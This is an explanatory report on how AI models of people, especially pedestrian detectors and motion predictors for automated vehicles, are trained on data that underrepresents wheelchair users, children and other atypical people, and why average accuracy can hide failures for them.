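# Whose Behavior AI Models of Humans Are Trained On, and Who Bears the Failures

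## What a model of a person is, and whom it can miss

Many AI systems contain a human model, a part that detects people, predicts what they will do or infers what they want. An automated vehicle uses one to share the street with pedestrians, and a streaming service uses one to rank films. Engineers usually fit the model to recordings of people rather than writing it by hand, and most people in those recordings look, move and choose in common ways. The model can therefore work well for most of the public but fail for a child, an older person with a walker, or anyone else whose appearance or behavior is rare in the recordings. AI systems meant to learn human values have the same problem, because they also start from records of what people do.

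### A wheelchair moving backward

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Canada, tells a much-repeated story in *We Count*, a talk she gave during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2015 she tested machine learning models that guide automated vehicles through intersections. She gave them the unusual case of a friend who propels her wheelchair backward, effectively but erratically. Every model chose to proceed through the intersection and would have hit the friend. The developers told Treviranus to come back once the models had seen more data about people in wheelchairs. When she did, the newer models made the same decision with greater confidence. According to Treviranus, the added data showed wheelchairs moving forward, which gave the models stronger statistical grounds for predicting that this one would too.

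This is a recollection, not a published experiment. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019), a report from the AI Now Institute at New York University, quotes it from Treviranus's October 2018 article "Sidewalk Toronto and Why Smarter Is Not Better". Neither the quoted passage nor the talk names the developers, gives the number of models or clips, or reports a confidence score. In 2018 Treviranus could "only presume" that the models had gone by the average behavior of wheelchairs, but in the later talk she states this explanation as fact.

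Other retellings differ on what went wrong. Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, calls the test anecdotal evidence and adds that the system did not recognize the friend as a person. That detail may come from the developers' reply. In the 2018 version, they said that their immature models could not yet recognize people in wheelchairs. If so, the two rounds of testing may have exposed different faults. The early models perhaps failed to find a person at all, while the later ones found a wheelchair user and expected her to roll the other way. Nobody can now check this. The story can support the claims that such a failure is possible and that more data of the usual kind need not fix it, but it is not evidence of how often vehicles make the mistake.

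### Four jobs

A model of a person may do any or all of four tasks. Separating them makes the uncertainty about the friend's case easier to see.

Detection means finding the people in a scene. Using signals from a car's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), the detector marts where it finds a person, usually with a label and a confidence score. The car then tracks anything labeled a person and brakes for it if necessary. The label matters because the car uses it to predict what an object will do. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, for example, a test car's software kept changing its label for a woman pushing a bicycle. Some detectors also make finer distinctions. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) compares four network designs on sorting wheelchairs into two device classes, as a source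 of context for accessible automated vehicles. It also covers selective deferral, in which the classifier gives no answer when its uncertainty is high.

Motion prediction forecasts a person's path over the next few seconds from their recent movement and surroundings. Drivers do this when they judge that someone on a crosswalk will reach the far curb before the car gets there. An automated vehicle uses the forecast to set its speed, so it may keep its speed if the predicted path clears the lane in time. When someone rolls backward in a wheelchair, the chair faces away from the direction of travel. A model that relies heavily on which way the chair faces will therefore forecast a path in the wrong direction.

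A model may also have to predict choices. A streaming service estimates which film a viewer will pick and puts it at the top of the screen. A pedestrian standing at the curb may step off or let a car pass, and a model can't predict which by extending the pedestrian's path, because there is no movement to extend. *PedSUMO* (2024), an addition to the traffic simulator SUMO, models how pedestrians' attributes affect whether they give way to automated vehicles at "unprioritized" crossings, where they are supposed to do so. The paper uses the output to study how these vehicles would affect city traffic, with the German city of Ingolstadt as a demonstration. A vehicle on the road could use a similar prediction to decide whether to yield.

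The last job is to infer what a person wants. A thermostat that learns from its owner uses each turn of the dial to estimate the temperature the owner likes, then heats the house to that temperature without being asked. This is called reward inference, which means working backward from behavior to the goals that would explain it. When someone behaves unusually, the model may wrongly infer the goals that explain most people's behavior.

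People make this mistake too, and an earlier article by Treviranus describes a case that could hardly be closer to the vehicle test. Treviranus (2017), in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, writes of a friend, Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes himself backward in his wheelchair with his feet. He moves faster than most pedestrians, craning his neck to see behind him. It is his most efficient and independent way of getting around. At intersections he runs the risk that a well-meaning stranger will doubt his competence or sobriety, grab the chair, turn it around and push him back onto the sidewalk. Because cerebral palsy also affects his speech, he has trouble explaining what he was doing. (The article reports no vehicle test, although the talk dates the first one to 2015. Adam is "he", whereas the friend in the later accounts is "she", so it is not certain that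 they are the same person.)

The strangers in this story see Adam and which way he is heading, but they misjudge what he wants while trying to help. An automated helper with perfect sensors could make the same mistake, so better detection alone would not solve the problem for people like him. Detection is still necessary, because if a detector misses someone altogether, the later steps cannot take that person into account.

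### Atypical for which data?

A human model gets its expectations from training data. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a voluntary national standard, defines training data as the labeled or structured examples from which a model learns. In supervised training, a common form, each example comes with the expected answer, such as an image with every pedestrian outlined. The training program compares the model's answers with the expected ones and adjusts the model to reduce the differences across the whole collection. Before training starts, developers decide where to record, what to label, and what to throw away. Treviranus points out that data cleaning commonly removes extreme cases as noise. A recording of someone crossing backward can therefore be discarded before the model is trained.

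In this report, a person is atypical when their appearance, movement or choices are rare in the data used to train a particular model. Much of the literature uses the word "outlier" instead. OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026) defines an outlier as an individual whose data lies outside, or at the edge of, the examples a model learns from. By this definition, whether someone is an outlier depends on the dataset, and the same person may be typical in a different one. A walking adult would be atypical for a model trained only on footage of wheelchair basketball, but nobody would conclude that something was wrong with the adult.

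Whether a person is atypical also depends on the model's task. A wheelchair user moving forward at walking pace may be rare in a detector's training images but follow a path that any motion predictor would handle. A runner who suddenly stops in the middle of the road has an ordinary appearance but moves in an unusual way. People without disabilities can be atypical too. *Outlier bias* (Deitz, 2023) lists wheelchair riders, people walking with service animals, and people walking with bicycles among those whom autonomous vehicles and delivery robots have failed to "see" or comprehend.

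Disability still raises the odds that a model will miss someone. OCAD University attributes this to the many ways the lives of people in marginalized groups can differ from those of larger populations, not to group membership itself. This view resembles the social model of disability, which Whittaker and colleagues describe as locating disability in environments and attitudes that disable people, whereas the older medical model locates it in an individual's body. A dataset is, in effect, another environment that somebody built with certain people in mind. The comparison has limits, and Whittaker and colleagues note criticism that strict versions of the social model play down real difficulties such as chronic pain.

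### How an audit compares groups

To find out whether a model treats people unequally, testers usually sort people into subgroups. A subgroup is a set of people who share a recorded attribute, such as children, wheelchair users, or women over 70. A disparity audit measures the system's errors separately for each subgroup and compares them. The auditor takes test images or recordings that the model has not trained on, marks who belongs to which subgroup, runs the system, and counts its errors. For a detector, the natural measure is the miss rate, the share of people present whom it fails to find. In an invented example, a detector misses 5 of 50 wheelchair users and 20 of 500 other pedestrians. The miss rates are 10% and 4%, so the audit has found a disparity. A single accuracy figure for everyone can hide such a gap.

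The method needs labels, and disability labels are hard to obtain. Moura argues that nobody can find disability-related gaps in performance unless the dataset accurately identifies disabled people, but warns that collecting this information exposes them to discrimination and further surveillance. Removing names does little to protect someone with a very unusual profile, because the profile itself can identify them. It is also hard to decide what the labels should be, because disability includes many different conditions. Some are invisible, and Whittaker and colleagues note that some come and go within a single day.

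Treviranus has a more basic objection. She argues that bias checks compare a bounded identity group with a default, but people with disabilities have no common bounded identifier in the data. Statistically, they share only their distance from the mean. Her friend's case shows how much this could matter. Suppose the added footage did help the later models with wheelchair users who roll forward, surely the great majority. An audit with one category for wheelchair users would have recorded an improvement, even though the models had become more confidently wrong about the friend. A separate category for people who propel themselves backward would reveal the problem, but an auditor would have to think of it beforehand and find enough such people to test. Audits are still useful for finding large gaps between broad groups, which a single anecdote cannot establish. But a small gap is less reassuring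 than it looks, because it doesn't show how the model treats unusual members of each group.

Accessibility Standards Canada uses the term "statistical discrimination" for the harm that reasoning from averages does to people far from the average, and holds that proportional representation in the data cannot fix it. This is plausible, because someone who is one in a million in the population will also be one in a million in a proportional dataset, and the model will have almost nothing to learn from. Whittaker and colleagues go further and write that no amount of additional data can solve the problem. The wheelchair test does not establish that. By Treviranus's account, the developers added data about people in wheelchairs generally, and nothing suggests that they sought out people who travel backward. The test therefore does not show whether deliberately over-representing rare cases would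 help. These sources are also not independent of one another, since Treviranus chaired the committee that wrote the Canadian standard and the *Trust Meter* comes from her university.

### Three questions that people run together

Discussions of biased AI often confuse who is in the data, whom the model gets wrong, and who is harmed by the error. These can be different people, and identifying each group requires its own kind of evidence.

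Counting the people in a dataset shows who is in it, but not how the model performs. OCAD University distinguishes under-representation, where the examples leave people out, from misrepresentation, where people are included but in proportions or settings that give a distorted picture. It adds that people with uncommon features are more likely to get unreliable results even when the training set includes them, because training favors a simplified picture that fits common cases best. Conversely, someone who appears nowhere in the data may still get good results if they resemble the people who do appear in the respects that matter for the task.

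Only a test can show for whom the model errs, and not every error injures someone. A detector that misses a person sitting well back from the road does them no harm, but missing a person at a crosswalk can kill them. Whether it does depends on the car's speed, whether another sensor or a human driver catches the mistake, and how well the person's body withstands an impact. If the detector mistakes a signpost for a pedestrian, the sudden braking affects the passengers instead. People can also be harmed without a collision. Accessibility Standards Canada counts psychological, social, economic and cultural harms along with physical ones, and uses the term "cumulative harm" for lesser harms that intersect and build up over time. Adam, turned around at one corner after another, would be a fair example.

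The people harmed by a model's failures are often not its customers. Whittaker and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a company that sold software for assessing job candidates from video interviews. Employers bought the software and gained whatever efficiency it offered, while an applicant whose face or voice did not fit the model's pattern for a successful worker could miss out on the job, sometimes without knowing that an AI system had been involved. Pedestrians are in a similar position, because they did not buy the car that predicts their movements and cannot correct its predictions.

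The Canadian standard treats the three matters separately. According to *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, organizations that follow the standard must prevent under-representation and misrepresentation in training data, report performance figures by group, and assess and reduce harms to people who are statistical minorities or outliers. Meeting one of these duties does not prove that an organization has met the others. Treviranus's test is mainly about error, because her friend was in recorded footage and in no danger, and only the models' developers could have counted what the models had learned from.

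## Who appears in the data

Dataset makers can leave people out at every step, from choosing the city and hour for filming to choosing which categories count when researchers compare models. They don't always explain these choices. nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, appeared in 2020, but some details of its creation went undocumented in academic work until *nuScenes Revisited* (2025).

### The place and the hour

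Researchers who predict pedestrians' movements often use three datasets, JAAD, PIE and TITAN, each recorded by a single camera on board a car. *Mitigating Out-of-distribution Challenges in Connected Vehicle-Infrastructure-Pedestrian Systems for Promoting Pedestrian Safety* (Xu and Wang, 2025), a report for the US Department of Transportation, describes who appears in them.

| | JAAD | PIE | TITAN |
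|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Kremenchuk, Ukraine (about 80% of clips); elsewhere in Ukraine, Canada, Germany, US | Toronto | Tokyo |
| Pedestrians | 2,580 | 1,835 | 8,588 |
| With an age label | about 648 | all | all |
| With a gender label | about 648 | all | none |

In JAAD, the people with age labels are mostly those close to the camera. York University's *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) Dataset*, the official page, lists age and gender among the attributes of every pedestrian, but *Sparse Pedestrian Character Learning for Trajectory Prediction* (2023) also counts such labels for only 686 people out of 2,786. (The totals vary a little. York University gives 2,793.)

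Annotators label age by how old a person looks, and in PIE they chose between child, young, adult and senior. To compare the datasets with a census, Xu and Wang count people up to 14 as children and people 65 and over as elderly, though the match must be rough near those ages. Children make up 0.9% of the pedestrians in PIE, which is less than their share of Toronto's population, and 1.4% of those in TITAN. That is about 17 children in Toronto and 120 in Tokyo, and researchers still have to divide them between training and testing. In all three datasets, adults make up a larger share than official population figures would predict, although the JAAD comparison used figures for all of Ukraine because Xu and Wang found no age figures for Kremenchuk.

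The paper offers three explanations but tests none of them. Children are often in school when the cars are filming. Older people walk less, so fewer of them pass the camera. Annotators who cannot see a distant figure clearly may label it an adult.

Under the first two explanations, the footage may be a fair sample of the street at that hour. That is not enough, because a car trained on weekday-morning footage will also drive past the school gate in the afternoon. Filming at other hours would help include schoolchildren, but it would do less to include people who avoid a street because it is hard for them to use. A camera at a corner with no curb ramp may record very few wheelchair users, however long it runs.

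### Small figures and doubtful ones

The third explanation concerns the annotators, and there is some evidence on how they work. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues, 2023), five annotators added labels by hand to more than 90,000 people in six datasets, recording each person's apparent age, sex, skin tone and means of transport, and whether the person was in a group.

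They first had to discard most of the people, because nobody can tell a man from a woman in a very small image. The original annotators had drawn a bounding box, a rectangle, around each person, and the team kept only people whose box had an area of at least 6,000 pixels. Of the 507,049 people in the six datasets, 107,856 had a box that large. At any given distance, this minimum removes more children than adults because smaller bodies tend to have smaller boxes, as *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), an audit of pedestrian detectors, also notes. The shares below cover only the people who met the minimum.

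| Dataset | Place | Children | Age unclear | Wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe area, Germany | 2.71% | 4.13% | 0 |
| Tsinghua-Daimler | Beijing | 0.32% | 1.40% | 0 |
| CityPersons | 27 cities, mostly German | 2.34% | 5.85% | 0.05% |
| EuroCity Persons | 31 cities in 12 European countries | 1.32% | 3.20% | 0.09% |
| BDD100K | several US cities | 0.94% | 3.64% | 0.08% |
| nuImages | Boston and Singapore | 0.95% | 2.72% | 0.04% |

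Together, the percentages imply roughly 60 wheelchair users among 90,000 people. The two zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the KITTI sample had a target of only 1,000 people and the Tsinghua-Daimler dataset is mainly about cyclists.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues told annotators to choose "kid" only for someone clearly distinguishable as one, up to about 12 years old and visibly smaller than an adult. Annotators who were uncertain could choose "unknown". If every person of unknown age were a child, the share of children would rise to 3.7% in nuImages and 8.2% in CityPersons. Most people of unknown age are presumably adults, so the real correction would be much smaller, but it could still be large relative to a starting figure of 1%.

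A second check comes from about 5,400 people whom all five annotators labeled. On age their agreement was 94.7%, which sounds excellent. But when nearly everyone in a sample is an adult, annotators will agree most of the time even if they are careless. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

k = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. For age, Pₑ was 90.9%, so k = (0.947 − 0.909) / (1 − 0.909), or about 0.42, near the bottom of the range that Fleiss called fair to good. Among the people whom no annotator marked "unknown", 50 were labeled "kid" by some of the five annotators and "adult" by others. If children were as common in this sample as in the full set, it would contain only 60 or 70 of them, so there would be nearly as many disputed cases as children. This makes Xu and Wang's suspicion credible but doesn't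 confirm it, since nobody knows the true ages.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues gave annotators no category for older people, because older adults are too difficult to tell from younger ones at the usual image size. An auditor who relies on these labels can compare how detectors perform on children and adults, but cannot assess how they perform on older people, even if the images include many of them.

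### Which labels count

Even a correct label may not affect how developers judge a model. Most developers compare models on a benchmark, a shared test with a fixed list of classes and scoring method. KITTI, the oldest of the six datasets, has classes for pedestrians, sitting persons and cyclists, but no separate class for wheelchair users.

nuScenes does have a wheelchair label. It is one of 23 classes that annotators could assign, and according to the unofficial *data card nuScenes* it has 503 boxes, against 2,066 for children and 208,240 for adults. (Scale AI, which worked on the annotation, gives the same figure for adults.) These are boxes and not people. One person gets a new box in each annotated frame, so the number of wheelchair users must be smaller still.

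The benchmark ignores all 503 wheelchair annotations. A table in the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, maps the 23 original classes onto the 10 that the detection test scores, and it lists "wheelchair" as "void". The tracking test leaves the class out too. The stated rule was to merge similar classes and remove those with fewer than 10,000 annotations.

The exclusion of wheelchair users depended on a judgment about who resembles a pedestrian, not on rarity alone. Police officers have 727 boxes, hardly more than wheelchairs, and children and construction workers also have fewer than 10,000 each. The dataset's makers kept all three groups by merging them into "pedestrian". They could have put wheelchair users there as well, but voided them, along with strollers and "personal mobility" devices.

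As a result, a detector can miss every wheelchair user in the test without losing points. If the scoring program deletes the void boxes, the detector may even score higher by missing these people, because correctly reporting a person at that spot would count as a false alarm. The labels are still in the dataset, and *nuScenes* came with public evaluation code and annotator instructions, so anyone can try to score wheelchair users separately.

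The classes in nuScenes distinguish pedestrians with mobility aids from those without, while KITTI's do not. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026), which introduces a dataset of mobility aids, wrongly lists nuScenes with KITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset among collections that do not make this distinction. The mistake is a reason for caution about its description of Waymo Open as well. Waymo's documentation does describe labels for 14 key points on the body, from the nose to the ankles, which help in modeling how pedestrians move. The points form a fixed template of a body with two arms and two legs. Annotators placed them by hand on a fraction of the people and marked whether each point was visible.

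Newer datasets still leave it unclear how to classify a person in a wheelchair. *Mixed Signals* (2025) defines pedestrians as individuals "traveling on foot", which includes people who walk or run. Its class for portable personal mobility vehicles covers electric scooters, hoverboards and segways.

A dataset can be designed to include people who use mobility aids. For *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction*, Ni, Kühnel and Jiang (2025) collected 11,196 images from eight heat-sensing cameras at an intersection, with separate classes for people with a wheelchair, a rollator (a wheeled walker), crutches, a walking stick or a white cane. They recorded from dawn to night in all four seasons and kept the number of images per season nearly equal. The dataset still has far more people without mobility restrictions than with them, because balancing the seasons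 does not change who passes through the intersection.

### Why disability is seldom a label

Part of the reason is that annotators work from pictures. They can see a wheelchair but not deafness or a heart condition. The "means of transport" label of Fernández Llorca and colleagues therefore records equipment and does not identify people who have a disability but no visible aid. The annotators had trouble even with visible traits. They disagreed about a person's sex in 14% to 42% of cases, depending on the dataset, often because one of them thought the picture was too unclear to decide. They would probably do worse at judging disability from posture or gait, and asking them to try would invite the stereotyping that the team was trying to limit by allowing "unknown" as an answer.

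Categories are also difficult to choose because an annotation tool needs a finite list, and, as Treviranus objects, disabled people share no bounded identifier in the data. Ni and colleagues avoid defining disability by grouping people according to what a traffic light should do for them. People with a wheelchair, rollator, crutches or walking stick can get up to 6 more seconds of green. People with a white cane can get up to 8 more seconds and a louder audible signal. People with luggage, a stroller or a dog form another group. This grouping is sensible for a traffic light, and it accounts for travelers with heavy suitcases, who also need time. But it doesn't help people who walk slowly without an aid, and a system with a different purpose would need different groups.

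Privacy is a reason to reveal less about the people in the data. Moura's warning about exposing disabled people applies especially to street footage, because passersby have not agreed to take part. The nuScenes team used automatic detection to find and blur faces in its images. Ni and colleagues chose thermal cameras partly because faces are hard to recognize in them. Both measures protect people, but they also remove clues that a later auditor would want, such as facial details that help in estimating age.

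Developers could instead ask people about themselves. Fernández Llorca and colleagues mention a video dataset in which more than 3,000 subjects stated their own age and gender. Self-reporting could also work for disability, with consent and some control over who sees the answers. But the subjects would be volunteers who know they are being filmed, so developers would learn less from them about how people behave on an ordinary street.

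### Bodies in the laboratory

Motion capture systems follow a body with cameras or worn sensors and reconstruct its skeleton. People use them in film, medicine, sports and robotics. *The Cadaver in the Machine* (Harvey, Sandhaus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 278 papers, from the 1930s on, about how researchers measured bodies and validated these systems. It found a narrower mix of people than in records of movement on the street, even though motion capture subjects are willing and close to the camera.

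To estimate the force on a knee, a system needs the mass and center of gravity of the thigh and calf, which nobody can measure directly in a living person. Much of the field relies on formulas from studies that the US Air Force funded. In one, Dempster dismembered and measured the cadavers of eight older white men for research on cockpit design. Another study used six male cadavers and excluded bodies with congenital anomalies, major surgical alterations, wasting or obesity. Later researchers proposed easier formulas and judged them by how well they matched Dempster's numbers.

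Validation still works in much the same way. In 97% of the validation studies that Harvey and colleagues examined, researchers compared a new system with an established one. A system that agrees well enough may then become the standard for the next. In 2005, for instance, one team tested a pressure-sensing walkway against a leading camera system and found strong but imperfect agreement. Twelve years later, another team called the walkway a "gold standard" and used it to test shoe insoles. An early error can pass unnoticed through a chain of such comparisons because each test only measures whether two systems agree.

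A separate check on different kinds of people could break the chain, but only 29 studies (12%) made one. Most compared healthy people with people who had a particular condition, such as Parkinson's disease. Four looked at sex, three at age and two at body type or weight. The samples behind other corrections were no broader. Markers on the skin shift relative to the bone, and in the early studies that measured this error, 26 of the 33 subjects whose sex was reported were men. Only 2 of 37 subjects were overweight.

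How much harm this does depends on what the system is used for. The cadaver formulas matter mainly for estimating force, and less for systems that only track joint positions. Skin movement, however, affects joint positions too. Harvey and colleagues cite one study that deliberately recruited people with diverse bodies and found that the mass distribution of limbs differs significantly by age and gender, which most formulas ignore. Their review shows where the assumptions came from and how rarely anyone tests them, but it does not measure how far a given system errs for a given person.

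The people a system should serve are sometimes absent from its data. Developers of fall detectors often train and test them on healthy actors who imitate an abnormal gait. Liu and colleagues filmed graduate students using wheelchairs, walkers and canes they didn't need. An actor can reproduce the look of a walker fairly well, but is much less likely to reproduce the speed, fatigue and habits of someone who has used one for years. A motion predictor would have to learn these traits.

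Behavioral experiments select people in another way. A participant has to hear about the study, get to the laboratory or own a suitable computer, understand the instructions, and answer with the keys or mouse the designer expected, often within a time limit. Researchers may then discard very slow or inconsistent answers, sometimes with good reason, because some participants aren't paying attention. But someone who answers through a screen reader or a single switch can look the same in the data as someone who has lost interest. This selection now matters for AI as well as psychology, because developers train AI systems directly on such experiments. Centaur, for example, is a language model fitted to participants' recorded choices.

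## Why good average accuracy can hide failure for unusual people

Training usually aims to lower a model's average error over all the examples. If every example comes from a person in exactly one group, that average is a weighted sum of the groups' errors, as Rolf, Worledge and colleagues show in *Representation Matters* (2021). In simplified notation:

L = Σ p_g L_g

The average error is L = Σ p_g × L_g, where p_g is group g's share of the training examples, L_g is the average error on its members, and Σ means adding up over all the groups. Each group therefore counts in proportion to its size, no matter how serious the errors on its members are. The same formula describes a benchmark score, except that p_g is the group's share of the test set.

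Suppose that 98% of the examples show typical people and 2% show atypical people, and that developers can have either of two models:

| | Error, typical people | Error, atypical people | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 × 1.0 + 0.02 × 5.0 = 1.080 |
| Model B | 1.10 | 2.0 | 0.98 × 1.10 + 0.02 × 2.0 = 1.118 |

Training would favor A, and a leaderboard would rank it higher, although its error for atypical people is two and a half times B's. B would have the lower average error only if atypical people made up more than about 3.2% of the examples. Wheelchair users are much rarer than that in driving data. Fernández Llorca and colleagues labeled 90,000 people, of whom roughly 60 were wheelchair users. At that share, cutting wheelchair users' error from 5.0 to 2.0 would lower the average by only 0.002, and an equally small increase in everyone else's error would cancel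 the gain.

The example assumes that developers must choose between A and B. A model that matched A on typical people and B on atypical people would have the lowest average error, so training would favor it. The conflict arises when a model is too simple to treat the two groups differently or lacks the information to do so.

How a developer measures error also affects how much unusual people count. Squared error gives outliers much more weight than Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors, as Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues note in *Space, Time, and Interaction* (2022), a classification of rare cases in road users' paths. A forecast that is 4 meters off counts 16 times as much as one that is 1 meter off under squared error, but only 7 times as much under Huber loss with a threshold of 1 meter. Developers may choose Huber loss to limit the effect of faulty measurements, but it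 also limits the influence of people who really move unusually.

Real models can differ in the way A and B do. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models that match images with text. Two of them scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition. The paper also tested the models on pictures of cars in which the background and a nearby object could suggest the wrong type of car. One of the two scored 86.4% on the combination of car and surroundings it handled worst, while the other scored 31.2% on its own worst combination.

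Similar gaps occur when the pictures show people. *CIFA* (2026), an audit of face analysis, reports a model with an overall accuracy of 92.34% but only 65.91% for its worst subgroup. Chance can explain part of such a gap when the worst score is picked from many small groups.

Auditors can also miss a gap by choosing the wrong groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined a model for detecting enlarged hearts. The share of real cases it caught ranged from 39% to 60% across groups defined by the usual recorded attributes, but from 10% to 98% across groups found by an automatic search.

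### Why one group's error is high

A high L_g shows that a problem exists but not how to repair it. Rolf and colleagues propose a formula that separates some of the possibilities:

L_g ≈ c₁ / n_g^s + c₂ / n^t + c₃

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number. The exponents s and t set how quickly error falls as examples are added, and the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ can differ between groups. The first term shrinks only with data from the group. The second shrinks with data from anyone, because some of what the model learns from one group applies to others. Adding more data of the same kind does not reduce the last term.

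If a group has too few examples, the first term is large and the fix is to collect more. Rolf and colleagues found in their experiments that the dataset's make-up was the most consistent determinant of performance. Giving extra weight to the few existing examples could also help, but less.

Models can also fail unusual people because the same cue can precede different behavior in them. Suppose a predictor's only input is the direction a wheelchair faces. In its data, 98% of the chairs roll 1 meter forward in the next second and 2% roll 1 meter backward. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96 meters forward. It is off by 4 centimeters for most people and by 1.96 meters for those who roll backward. Ten times as much footage with the same mix would produce the same forecast. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses the term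 "feature conflict" for cases in which the features that serve the majority best differ from those the minority needs. It proposes training separate classifiers on different parts of the data.

Separate predictors help only if an input shows which one to use. In the wheelchair example, the missing input is the chair's recent motion, and half a second of it would usually be enough to choose. Similarly, Rösch and colleagues note that a car running a red light can follow the same path as one crossing on green, so a model needs the state of the light to tell them apart. They also list age, intentions and destination among the factors that shape a path, and developers rarely have all of these.

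Some behavior is hard to predict from any available input. Rösch and colleagues describe a pedestrian who stops in the middle of the road to tie her shoes, with no sign of it in her earlier path. If members of one group do such things more often, the model's error for that group will stay higher. The sensible response is to forecast a wider range of paths and slow the car. But developers should be reluctant to conclude that a group is inherently unpredictable, because a missing input raises the error floor c₃ in the same way. A wheelchair user who swerves for no visible reason may be avoiding a pothole that the camera did not record.

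The labels may also be wrong. Whittaker and colleagues quote the disability scholar Karen Nakamura, who warns that the people who train vehicle vision systems may fail to recognize wheelchair users. Random labeling mistakes tend to average out in a large dataset, but consistent ones do not. If annotators regularly mark a person in a wheelchair as an object, training the model on more of their labels will reinforce the mistake. An audit that uses those labels will count the mistake as correct, so only relabeling the data can fix it.

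Developers can narrow down why a model is less accurate for some groups by training one model on everyone and a separate model on each group, then comparing the accuracy gap between groups in each case. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) uses the ratio of the two gaps to measure how much sharing a model widens the gap. If the gap is much larger with the shared model, conflicting patterns in the groups' data are a likely cause. If it is just as large with separate models, scarce data, poor labels or hard-to-predict behavior are more likely causes. In the paper's mathematical analysis of linear models and a simplified kind of neural network, some gaps persist however many parameters the shared model has.

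### How a model becomes more confident and stays wrong

In Treviranus's wheelchair test, the newer models reportedly made the same mistake with greater confidence. A simple estimate shows how this could happen. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula from probability theory, applies when someone has watched n cases and seen a certain outcome in k of them. It gives that outcome a probability in the next case of

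(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The added 1 and 2 correspond to assuming, before seeing any data, that every rate of the outcome is equally likely. They also keep the estimate above zero when the outcome has not happened yet. If every wheelchair in the data moved the way it faced, k = 0 for backward motion. Its estimated probability is 1/12, or about 8%, after 10 cases and 1/1002, or about 0.1%, after 1,000.

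The lower figure of 0.1% would be accurate for wheelchair users as a whole if one in 1,000 of them were traveling backward at any moment. But it is badly wrong for someone who often travels that way. The rule assumes that the next case resembles a random draw from the earlier ones, which was not true of Treviranus's friend.

Now suppose that the model also receives a brief, noisy measurement of the chair's motion, and that this reading is 100 times as likely if the chair is rolling backward as if it is rolling forward. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, multiplies the odds of backward motion by 100:

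| Earlier cases | Odds before the reading | Odds after it | Probability of backward motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 forward | 1 to 11 | 100 to 11 | 90% |
| 1,000 forward | 1 to 1,001 | 100 to 1,001 | 9% |

The same reading leads to the right forecast when the model has little data and to the wrong one when it has much more. A second, independent reading of the same quality would raise the 9% to 91%, although successive readings from one sensor are seldom fully independent. Neural networks do not explicitly calculate this way, so the calculation shows only that Treviranus's explanation is coherent.

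### Can more data solve the problem?

Whittaker and colleagues argue that no amount of additional data can fix this, because more data reinforce what the model treats as normal and make people outside it even more extreme outliers. The calculation supports this claim for more data of the same kind, but not for additional data in general. If the data also include 50 people rolling backward alongside the 1,000 rolling forward, the rule gives backward motion a probability of 51/1052, or about 5%. That alone would not reverse the forecast, but it might justify slowing down. With the noisy reading, the probability rises to 84%.

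A model that gives enough weight to velocity may not need such examples, because it could predict the friend's path correctly by extending the chair's current motion. This would fail if she were waiting at the curb, since she would not yet be moving. Developers also cannot record every rare way of getting around in advance. The weaker claim that developers cannot rely on data alone is therefore reasonable.

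Collecting rare cases can work better than collecting more of everything. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that adding rare scenarios to a driving model's data was more effective than adding randomly chosen ones. Over-representing a small group can even improve average accuracy. Suppose each group's error is inversely proportional to its number of examples, with the same constant for both groups. By the formula of Rolf and colleagues, a group that makes up 2% of the population should then make up 12.5% of the training data to minimize average error. Below that share, another example from the small group reduces average error more than another from the large one.

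In real datasets, training on more data from a group does not always make a model more accurate for that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied a group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points while keeping the total fixed. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether it had trained on no older patients or only older patients. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none from that source. None of three common explanations consistently predicted which groups would gain from a larger share: that a group gains more if it was scarce in earlier training, if the model did badly on it at first, or if its positive and negative cases were unbalanced.

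Alloula and colleagues propose instead that the result depends on how far apart the two groups are in the model's internal representations. Where the groups overlap, what the model learns from one also applies to the other, and each group's share of the training data matters little. The team proved a limited version of this for models in which training changes only the last layer. Developers could measure this distance to decide whose data to collect first, though the experiments did not include pedestrians.

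Adding data from other places can reduce accuracy for some groups. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 intensive care patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. For one hospital, adding data from any other hospital raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". Across the hospitals, raising a group's share of the data had no statistically significant relation to accuracy for that group. Adding wheelchair data from another city might likewise fail to improve accuracy for wheelchair users if that city's streets, cameras or wheelchairs were different.

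### Does scale narrow the gaps?

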